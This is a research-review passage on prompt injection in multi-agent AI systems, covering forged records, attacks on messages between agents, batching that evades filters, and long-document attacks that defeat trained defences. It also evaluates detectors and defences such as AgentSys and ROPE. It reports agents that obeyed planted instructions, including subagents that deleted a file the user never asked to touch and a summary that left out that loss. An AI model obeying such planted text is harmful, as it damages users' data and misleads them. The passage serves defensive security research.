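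The attacks that worked were forgeries that made false factual claims. The plain injected instructions that Wang and Mannby tried all failed, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker subagent makes these products follow an attacker's instructions. The forgeries failed in a code repository, where the agent could check a claim with a single search. That fits the verification hypothesis, though a repository differs from an archive in other ways.

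The orchestrators' near-perfect record when working alone, two failures in 1,080 runs, covers only forgeries that they were good at catching. Across all the forgeries with both warning signs, orchestrators working alone failed in 331 of 1,980 runs, or 17%. Most of those failures came from Codex, which accepted 172 of 180 forged corrections. When the researchers removed both signs from the correction, Opus 5 failed 175 times alone and 173 times with Haiku, and GPT-5.6-sol failed every time either way.

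Delegation therefore adds risk when a forgery would fool the subagent but not the orchestrator. The researchers designed their forgeries to do this, and nobody has measured how common such forgeries are in real files.

Which model is weaker can also depend on the type of deception. In a simulated comparison of 18 models, those that accepted fewer forged documents tended to accept more unsupported claims from fellow agents. Opus 5 accepted 91% of the forged documents but none of the claims, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted 8% of the documents and 51% of the claims.

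A weaker subagent can reduce the success of an attack that takes several steps. When Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o as the orchestrator in the CrewAI framework, their web attack ran malicious code 62% of the time with GPT-4o subagents and 30% with GPT-4o-mini. The file version succeeded 68% of the time with GPT-4o subagents and 70% with GPT-4o-mini. As with very long contexts, a less capable agent may fail at the attacker's task.

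### Attacks on the messages between agents

The planner and the agents that carry out its plan are not equally valuable targets. In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested systems with one planner, which breaks up the user's request, and one executor, which calls the tools. They adapted 84 user tasks from AgentDojo and inserted an attacker's text at different points. The table shows how often the inserted text led to a harmful action, such as setting up a recurring payment to the attacker.

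| Where the attacker's text was inserted | GPT-5 mini and nano | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's first input | 82% | 89% |
| Planner's message to the executor | 61% | 85% |
| Executor's report to the planner | 76% | 78% |

Attacks on the planner's first input worked best with both model families. Dong and colleagues suggest that a misled planner distorts every later subtask, while a misled executor usually spoils only its own. Attacks that changed the system prompts had less consistent results. For harmful actions, the GPT system failed 84% of the time when the attacker altered the planner's prompt and 71% when the attacker altered the executor's, but the Gemini system failed 85% of the time in both cases.

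These rates assume the attacker can write directly into private messages or system prompts, which someone who plants a web page can't do. They measure how bad a compromise would be rather than how likely it is. The last row is closest to an ordinary injection, because the executor's report includes tool results that could carry an attacker's text.

*PEAR* is consistent with the forged-record experiment. The subagent that reads untrusted material may be the easiest to mislead, while a hijacked planner may do the most damage. Using the best model as the planner would protect the planner but leave that subagent exposed.

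*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, published in September 2026, compares more routes of attack. It tests six agents that analyse financial documents, with separate agents for tasks such as retrieval, coding and compliance. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, attacks through messages between agents 31%, cascades that manipulate the orchestrator 28%, and direct attacks in the user's input 19%.

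Those figures are probably high for current systems. The researchers tested three 2024 models and reported the highest rate for each attack, after revising attack texts that had failed in early rounds. They also didn't test a single-agent version for comparison, so the figures can't show whether six agents are riskier than one.

In these results, messages between agents were a less effective attack route than tool outputs. An attacker may also need both, because several of the message attacks start from an agent that is already compromised. An outsider would first have to compromise that agent, perhaps through a tool output. Handing work to another agent therefore adds a channel for attack, but it can also add a step that the attacker must complete. If the 43% and 31% are the chances of two independent steps, the whole attack would succeed about 13% of the time.

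### When the checker obeys the same page

A subagent sent to check another's work can be hijacked by the same web page. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked for Python advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The first subagent fetched the page and deleted the file. The orchestrator then sent a second subagent to verify the work. The second subagent fetched the page itself, confirmed that the headings and topics were right, and carried out the deletion instruction too. The final answer summarised the Python advice and didn't mention the missing file.

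The benchmark secretly gives one of the four subagents a risky goal, which in this run was to do what the injection asked. That goal alone may have been enough to make the subagent comply. But two subagents obeyed the injection, so at least one did so without such a goal. All four ran on the same model, Minimax-M2.5, so they probably shared its weaknesses. The checker also had permission to delete files, though it didn't need that permission to confirm a page's headings.

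This was one illustrative run out of 27,826, so it doesn't show how often checkers fail in this way. The wider results suggest that the orchestrator often fails to follow good advice even when it receives it. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and agent software.

Checks worked better when they came early and from a different model family. In runs where all four subagents replied and some evidence contradicted another response, the risk reached the final result 13% of the time if the orchestrator changed course before acting and 57% if it did so afterwards. Mao and colleagues also found that when one subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still preferred that response 24% of the time if the subagent was from its own model family and 3% if it was from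 another.

### Does the number of agents matter?

The effect of adding agents depends partly on how the system combines their work. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the chance of a compromise rose from 24% with one agent to 86% with seven when the system acted if any agent proposed the harmful action. If seven agents each independently had a 24% chance of proposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 85%, so this rule explains nearly all of the increase.

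A different rule would reverse the effect. If the same seven agents voted and the system acted only on a majority, the chance of a compromise would be

P(at least 4 of 7) = Σ C(7, j) · 0.24^j · 0.76^(7−j), for j from 4 to 7,

which is about 6%. Both calculations assume independent failures. If all seven always failed on the same attacks, as copies of one model often might, the chance would stay at 24% under either rule.

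*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) tested a system that gives the same subtask to a group of agents and aggregates their answers. Attack success fell slightly as the groups grew, and also fell when the agents drew on a larger pool of different models.

Mao and colleagues found that consulting more subagents had a mixed effect. Among runs in which at least one subagent gave unsafe advice, requiring the orchestrator to consult all four cut its adoption of unsafe claims from 64% to 34%. But the risk still reached the final result about 24% of the time, compared with 29% when the orchestrator could choose how many to consult. The extra subagents contradicted the risky response more often, but they also supported it more often. This comparison doesn't account for the orchestrator being more likely to receive unsafe advice in the first place when it consults more subagents.

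In those tests, several agents look at the same problem. Subagents more often do different jobs, and the results for that setup are no more consistent. When Naik and colleagues added a report writer and a calendar agent to their two subagents, GPT-4.1-mini's leak rate hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked about half as often, and GPT-4.1 leaked more often at two of the three database sizes and less often at the other.

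*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) varied the number of specialists under an orchestrator, though it tested harmful requests from users rather than injections. GPT-5.4 completed 11% of the harmful tasks alone, 11% with two specialists, 14% with three and 7% with four. There were only 44 harmful tasks, so these results differ by three tasks at most. The effect on harmless tasks was clearer, with completion falling from 42% for the lone agent to 22% with four specialists.

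The choice of model has a more obvious effect. *ORBIT* (2026) found it was the largest factor in its security tests. On harmful browser tasks, the success rate of attacks against single agents with no defences ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of width, which would require adding subagents while holding constant the planted text, the model reading it and the way of combining reports. Naik and colleagues came closest, and their results vary by model with no consistent direction. There is better evidence that the cheaper models often used in wider systems increase the risk than that width itself does. If the Lisbon assistant gave its three jobs to three copies of its own model, it would probably be about as easy to deceive as before. Using a cheaper model to read the travel sites would be a bigger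 concern, especially if the assistant then booked a hotel based on that model's summary.

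## Which defences hold as load grows?

Defences that limit what untrusted text can do hold up better under load than defences that rely on recognising an attack. Detectors and models trained to resist attacks can both fail when an input is long or contains many tasks, although training on crowded prompts almost completely fixed one such weakness. But limits on tools and data block some legitimate work, and an attacker can still feed the agent false information.

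### Detectors on long documents

A detector is a program, usually a small model, that flags text that seems to contain an injection. It can raise a false alarm on a clean document or miss a poisoned one. Liu and colleagues ran nine detectors on the long documents in LongPIBench, using the fake official notice as the attack. The ranges in the table cover the benchmark's four tasks.

| Detector | False alarms on clean documents | Poisoned documents missed |
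|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding classifier | 0% | 100% |

Four of the nine defences gave the same answer for every document, so they could not distinguish attacks from clean documents. PIShield did best on code changes, where it raised no false alarms and missed 13% of the attacks, but it missed 85% of the poisoned emails. Results on real documents were similar.

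These figures don't show that length caused the misses. The fake notice reads like ordinary office prose, so a detector trained on cruder attacks might also miss it in a short email.

### How false alarms build up across segments

One remedy is to cut a long document into short segments and check each one separately. Liu and colleagues tried this, flagging a document if any of its segments set off the detector. Shorter segments led to fewer misses but more false alarms, and no segment length gave any detector a good balance between the two.

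Some of this is arithmetic. Let f be the chance that the detector wrongly flags a clean segment, and k the number of segments. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a clean document is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Suppose f is 1%, whatever the segment length, and the document has 10,000 tokens.

| Segment length | Number of segments | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 1% |
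| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 10% |
| 500 tokens | 20 | 18% |
| 100 tokens | 100 | 63% |

To keep the false alarm rate for the whole document at 1% with 100 segments, the rate per segment, f, would have to fall to about 0.01%. A detector set that strictly would miss more of the less obvious attacks.

False alarms can also make a detector look better at catching attacks than it is. If m is the chance of missing the segment that contains the injection, a poisoned document gets through only when the detector misses that segment and raises no false alarm on the others:

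P(missed) = m(1 − f)^(k−1).

With m at 50%, f at 1% and 100 segments, this comes to 18%. The detector would flag 82% of poisoned documents while detecting only half of the injections. If the system deleted only the flagged segments, many of those documents would still contain the attack.

Segments of one document share a style, so their false alarms probably cluster, and the real totals should be lower than if errors were independent. The problem still grows with an agent's workload. If the Lisbon assistant ran a detector with a 1% false alarm rate on 200 clean emails per run, false alarms would interrupt 87% of its runs, assuming independent errors. Checking each piece separately also helps an attacker who splits an instruction into fragments.

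### Did length defeat the trained model?

MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions in the part of a prompt reserved for untrusted data. Liu and colleagues report attack success rates of 0% to 1% against it on three older, shorter benchmarks and 78% on LongPIBench. They conclude that short tests make defences look much more effective than they are.

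In that comparison, the tasks changed along with the length, and the attack may have changed too. According to the text, every benchmark used the same combined attack, which pairs a fake notice that the task is complete with an order to ignore earlier instructions. But for every defence, the LongPIBench figures match the four-task averages for the fake notice alone.

The undefended baseline is also doubtful. The defence tests are supposed to use Llama-3.1-8B, but the baseline's attack success rates for emails and code, 97% and 94%, match those the paper reports elsewhere for Qwen3-8B. The paper's other results for Llama-3.1-8B are 70% and 87%. With those figures, the undefended average would be 89% rather than 98%, and MetaSecAlign's training would have lowered attack success on long documents by only about 11 percentage points.

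The controlled test on paper review is better evidence because it kept the attack and the task the same. The next table compares it with the older benchmarks. The table's last column uses the paper-review results from the main comparison, because the controlled test's row for full papers repeats the four-task averages.

| Defence | Older benchmarks | Abstract only | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
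|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28–67% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Restating the task after the document | 28–62% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| SecInfer | 0–1% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| PromptLocate | 0% | 13% | 19% | 56% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0–1% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

SecInfer, which uses extra computation when the model answers, failed almost as badly on abstracts as on full papers, so input length can't explain why it did so much worse on LongPIBench than on the older benchmarks. The cause must be the wording of the attack or the nature of the task.

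MetaSecAlign 8B, by contrast, resisted the same notice in every abstract and in nearly every abstract with two added sections, but followed it in every full paper. On real conference submissions, it followed the notice 99% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that a longer input can overcome trained resistance, and the failure was sudden rather than gradual. Tests at several lengths between two added sections and a full paper would show when the model starts to fail.

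The result covers one small model, MetaSecAlign 8B, and Liu and colleagues warn that the 70-billion-parameter version may behave differently. Length may not be the 8B model's only weakness. On real résumés, it followed the notice every time, while the undefended model did so 42% of the time.

PromptLocate did best on average. It first runs the DataSentinel detector, then finds the planted passage and deletes it before the model reads the document. But DataSentinel flagged every clean paper, so PromptLocate would also search those for passages to delete. The attack success rates don't show how much legitimate text it would remove.

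### Filters and training for crowded prompts

Adding tasks to a prompt can weaken a filter as much as making the prompt longer. Kim and colleagues tested three moderation systems on prompts containing one harmful question and a growing number of harmless ones. The table shows how often each system flagged the prompt.

| Questions in the prompt | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's filter | Microsoft's Azure filter |
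|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 69% | 37% |
| 3 | 63% | 57% | 22% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% | 19% |
| 9 | 27% | 43% | 19% |

A filter for unusual text would do no better. Such filters flag text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The harmful questions had an average perplexity of 27 on their own and 7 in batches of nine, below the 10 for ordinary mathematics problems.

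Questions in a list have clear boundaries, so a filter could check them one at a time. That should bring Llama Guard 4 back to about 92%, though each check would add another chance of a false alarm. Kim and colleagues' comparison covers only whole batches, so it does not test this.

They had more success with training. They built 500 batches of five questions and used them to train two models in two ways. Each batch had one harmful question in a random position. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the ideal reply, which refuses the harmful question and answers the rest. Direct preference optimisation taught them to prefer a safe reply over an unsafe one. The next table gives attack success rates on batches of twelve questions, averaged over positions of the harmful question.

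| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 28.3% |
| Imitation | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| Preference | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The two methods reward different things. Imitation raises the probability of every word in the ideal reply, and in a batch of five, most of those words answer harmless questions that the model already answers well. Preference training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ),

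where y⁺ is the safe reply, y⁻ the unsafe one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training pushes. Only the gap between the two replies matters. If both contain the same harmless answers, those largely cancel out, which leaves the response to the harmful question as the main thing to learn.

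Kim and colleagues argue that preference training's better results support their explanation of the weakness, which is that a batch shrinks a difference in reward that preference training restores. If the models had only lacked practice with batches, they argue, imitation should have been enough. Their explanation is plausible, but preference training also shows the model a bad reply to avoid, which imitation never does, so it might have worked better whatever the cause of the weakness.

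The improvement carried over from batches of five to batches of twelve, to new harmful questions, and to kinds of harmless question that the training hadn't included. Accuracy on mathematics problems changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse batches.

No adaptive attacker has tested this result. Kim and colleagues leave to future work whether someone could design a batch that gets past the training, and adaptive attacks have beaten many other defences that first reported attack success rates near zero. The experiment also dealt with jailbreaks rather than agent hijacking. To protect an agent in the same way, developers would need pairs of whole runs, one that finishes the user's tasks and ignores a planted instruction and one that obeys it. The collapse of MetaSecAlign 8B suggests that some of those runs should include very long documents.

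### Keeping raw text away from the main agent

AgentSys, a defence built by Wen and colleagues, restricts what the main agent receives from tools, so it doesn't rely on spotting the attack. Before the main agent calls a tool, it declares which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A worker agent reads the tool's output in a separate context and fills in those fields. The worker doesn't have access to the user's request, and the system discards its context afterwards. The main agent gets only the completed fields, so a planted paragraph can't stay in its context for the rest of the job.

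Workers can call more tools if they need to. Before any call that could change something, such as one that sends an email, another model compares the call with the user's request and the list of earlier calls. That model never reads the tool outputs. If it rejects the call, a sanitiser strips the output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

Wen and colleagues tested versions of AgentSys on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

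| Version | Attack success | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Separate contexts only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Checker and sanitiser only | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |

Separate contexts provided most of the protection against hijacking. The checker and sanitiser mattered more for usefulness, because they let a worker recover from a suspicious result instead of failing.

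No attack succeeded against AgentSys in runs of four or more tool calls, but this does not show that the design holds up over long jobs. The published rates imply only about six successful attacks in more than 900 attempts, so few that chance could easily leave the longer runs without one.

The usefulness results are more informative about load. Wen and colleagues report that undefended agents scored 44% on short tasks and 19% on long ones. These figures add up to the overall score of 63.5%, so they are each group's contribution to the total, not completion rates within the group. AgentSys scored 40% and 25% on the same scale. Separate contexts therefore lowered the score by about 4 points on short tasks and raised it by about 6 on long ones, where an ordinary agent's context fills up with old tool results.

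The fields that the worker returns are the main opening for an attacker. A field that should hold a name can hold a sentence, and the main agent accepts any valid JSON, a common data format, without strictly checking it against the fields it asked for. Wen and colleagues wrote an attack telling the worker to add an extra field containing the attacker's instruction. This raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 1.4%, and automated rewriting raised the rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks.

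The map-reduce design pattern uses the same kind of separation for large collections. A separate model call reads each document and returns a small result, and a final step combines the results. Suppose an assistant has to count the invoices among 200 emails. If each reader can return only yes or no and ordinary code adds up the answers, a planted instruction in one email can change the count by at most one, no matter how many other emails there are.

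This protection depends on limiting what each reader can return. If the readers return free-form summaries and a language model combines them, that model reads 200 pieces of text that attackers might influence. Hijacking then becomes possible again, and each additional document gives attackers another opportunity.

### Controlling where values come from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that lets the agent read everything but checks its actions. Developers first list every tool that can change something and every parameter through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of an email. For each task, a model called the router uses the user's request and other trusted information to set where the value of each listed parameter may come from. The router never reads web pages or emails.

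Some parameters can take values only from the request itself. Others can also take them from a sender the user named, or from protected records such as past orders. A call goes ahead only if

v_p ∈ Allowed_t(rule_p) for every listed parameter p,

where v_p is the proposed value and Allowed_t contains the values that the rule accepts at step t. For rules about origin, the value must appear whole in a trusted text, so a text that names joana@example.com doesn't authorise ana@example.com. Ordinary code makes this comparison, which leaves no model for an attacker to persuade.

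In the Lisbon example, ROPE would work roughly like this:

1. **Setting the rules.** The user asks the assistant to sort the inbox, book the trip and summarise ten pages. The request names no one to email, so the router allows emails only to the user's own address.
2. **Reading.** The assistant reads the tenth page, which tells it to send the passport scan to an outside address. ROPE marks the whole page as untrusted because anyone could have written it.
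3. **The attempted hijack.** Suppose the assistant obeys and tries to send the email. The address appears only on the untrusted page, so the call fails.
4. **The booking.** The assistant finds a good hotel, but the hotel's payment details appear only on its website. ROPE blocks that payment too, unless the user supplies the details or names a source that the system can authenticate.
5. **The summaries.** The assistant reports back to the user. ROPE checks tool calls rather than replies, so a page could still mislead the assistant into writing a false summary.

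The protection in step 3 is the same whether the assistant reads ten pages or ten thousand. If a detector can miss an attack, each new page gives the attacker another chance. But the address can't pass the check in step 3, so reading more pages doesn't make it more likely to get through.

Ma and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers a run of any length, for parameters that have a rule about where their values may come from. The difficult case is a record that the agent writes early in a job and trusts later, since an attacker's value could enter through it. The proof works one call at a time. If the records hold only trusted values before a call, and any value the call writes into them has passed a rule at least as strict as the rules for its later use, then they hold only trusted values afterwards.

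This defence works only if the platform identifies senders correctly and developers list every dangerous parameter. An agent with more tools needs a longer list, so developers have more chances to leave something out.

The set of accepted values also grows during a run, because each trusted email the agent reads may contain new addresses and account numbers. An attacker can't add a value to this set but may influence which one the agent picks. A planted page could therefore still get the agent to email the wrong colleague, and in a long job the agent has more colleagues to choose from. The proof still holds, because it doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose correctly.

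### Results and costs

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of GitHub, shopping and daily-life tasks in which agents often have to change their plans. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 46.7% to 36.7%. Across four models, attack success with ROPE was 0.2% to 0.3%.

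ROPE was also tested against AgentLAB's staged task injections, which lead an agent to the attacker's goal through several plausible steps. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 70% against Qwen3-235B and 29% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. None succeeded against ROPE, though with about 250 cases for each model, the true rate could still be about 1%. DRIFT, a defence that has a language model judge departures from an expected plan, let through 11% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 25% on Qwen3-235B.

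This fits the theory, because spreading an attack over several steps doesn't change where the attacker's address came from. But the test didn't include AgentLAB's other environment attacks. For example, a biased product description could still influence a shopping agent if the user hasn't specified a product.

CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before any model reads untrusted text, reduces the agent's usefulness more. In Wen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, no attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 30% of user tasks, compared with 64% for an undefended agent. It also used about seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while AgentSys used four times as many. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks. A program written in advance suits a request that spells out the steps, but it can't easily handle "follow the instructions in John's email",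 because the steps are in the email.

Both teams tested CaMeL as a rival to their own design, and the AgentDojo result used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model. A model that writes better programs might complete more tasks, though it still couldn't base its plan on information it hasn't read.

ROPE's failures show why it is hard to avoid blocking some legitimate tasks. Across Ma and colleagues' tests without attacks, 215 of 411 tasks failed. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of the failed tasks, and in 83 of those the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. In one case the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number was only on the bill. An origin check can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, so it blocks the payment in either case.

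### What restricted agents still get wrong

Ma and colleagues classified all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent contacted someone the user had chosen but included the attacker's content, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from untrusted text.

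Separate contexts have a similar limit. An AgentSys worker that reads a forged invoice can return a false amount in the correct field. The main agent never receives the invoice, so it can't detect a forgery that the worker missed, as in the forged-record tests on subagents.

These errors can still increase with load. An agent that summarises a hundred pages has more chances to repeat a false claim than one that summarises ten, no matter how its tools are restricted.

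### Checking each action

Some defences let the agent work normally, then check for an attacker's influence just before it acts. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by rerunning the agent after each tool result without carrying out any of its actions. Some reruns replace the user's request with a neutral question about the tool result, and others remove suspicious passages from that result. If the agent proposes an action only when a passage is present, the passage probably caused it. AgentSentry then removes the passage and lets the job continue. It also compares the last three tool results to catch influence that builds up gradually.

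On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against AgentSentry with any of the three models tested. When there was no attack, it wrongly interfered in two to five of the benchmark's 97 tasks, or 2% to 5%. Those tasks are fairly short. If the risk of a false alarm grew with the number of steps, a 2% risk would become about 18% in a task ten times as long. The extra work would also grow, since each tool result can require up to four reruns with everything the agent has read so far.

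In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on longer jobs. They planted attacks in the material that Claude Code and Codex read while working, and kept 479 cases in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal while continuing its main task. In one, a false note in a payment record led the agent to issue an extra refund of $3,612.59. For each action that could have lasting effects, their auditor traces where the action's details came from and what influenced the agent's decision to take it.

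With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, the defence blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack, but also 6% of harmless actions in Claude Code and 8% in Codex. A 6% error rate is manageable in a short run, but an agent that takes 20 harmless actions would have a 71% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a block. They also excluded attacks aimed at the auditor, which has to read the attacker's text to do its job.

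### Measures that respond to load

Developers could also change how an agent works as its load rises. The evidence for such measures varies a lot.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Restating the user's goal | Tested on agents and long documents |
| A fresh context for each tool call | Tested on agents, as AgentSys |
| A fresh context for each user task | Proposal, with indirect support from AgentSys |
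| A cap on steps | Tested on a small scale, on short tasks |
| A cap on sources | Proposal, based on arithmetic |
| Fewer permissions as untrusted material accumulates | Proposal, with tests of fixed limits |
| Stronger readers for untrusted sources | Proposal, with support from tests on forged records |

Restating the goal is the easiest defence to add. The system repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the model reads it shortly before its next decision. In Wen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 31% to 15% with almost no loss of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut attack success from 26% to 19% on GPT-4o, and that the agent completed more tasks when there was no attack, 85% instead of 78%. But the effect depended on the type of attack. Attack success fell from 30% to 11% for injections written like tool documentation, but didn't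 fall for short commands hidden in data fields.

Restating the task barely helped on the long documents in LongPIBench, and it did no better on abstracts, so length doesn't explain why this defence is weak there. A reminder to review the paper doesn't conflict with a notice that tells the model which score to give, so the model can follow both.

Giving each task a fresh context would split the Lisbon job into three sessions, each with only the access it needs. That would limit the damage from one hijack, but the agent would still read all the planted instructions and might obey them just as often. Separate sessions also can't easily share information, which matters if the trip dates are in an email.

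Caps on steps and sources are less promising than they sound. In the small experiment on injection depth, the turn limit had little effect on attack success, though the tasks were short. A tight cap could cut off a staged attack before its last step, but it would also cut off long legitimate jobs.

A cap on sources lowers the risk only if the agent reads less in total. In the earlier example, reading 1,000 items gave a 39% chance of at least one hijack. Limiting each run to 100 items cuts the chance per run to about 5%, but if the user starts ten runs to finish the job, the overall chance is still 39%. The cap would still limit how much one hijacked run could affect, but it could also make false information harder to detect.

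Permissions that shrink during a run are more promising, because they limit damage without requiring anyone to spot an attack. An agent could start with all its tools, then lose the ability to send messages or make payments once it has read something from an unknown source. Tests of a fixed version, which removes tools before the agent starts if the task doesn't seem to need them, are somewhat encouraging. On AgentDojo, Wen and colleagues found that this version cut attack success from 31% to 8% and lowered the share of tasks completed by only two percentage points. But on AgentDyn, where the agent often discovers partway through that it needs another tool, Ma and colleagues found that it blocked most legitimate work.

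Shrinking permissions would face the same problem in long jobs. If each step has a 30% chance of exposing the agent to untrusted material, the agent would still have full permissions after ten steps in only 3% of runs. It would lose them early in almost every long job, so the user would have to approve most emails and payments. Doing the sensitive steps first would help when the task allows it, but the Lisbon assistant has to read about hotels before it can book one.

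Using stronger models to read sources helps against a different threat, the forged records that fooled cheaper subagents. A system could save money by using a cheap model for familiar sources and sending only unfamiliar ones to the strongest model. This sorting is vulnerable to an attacker who takes over a colleague's email account, because the cheap model would read the attacker's messages.
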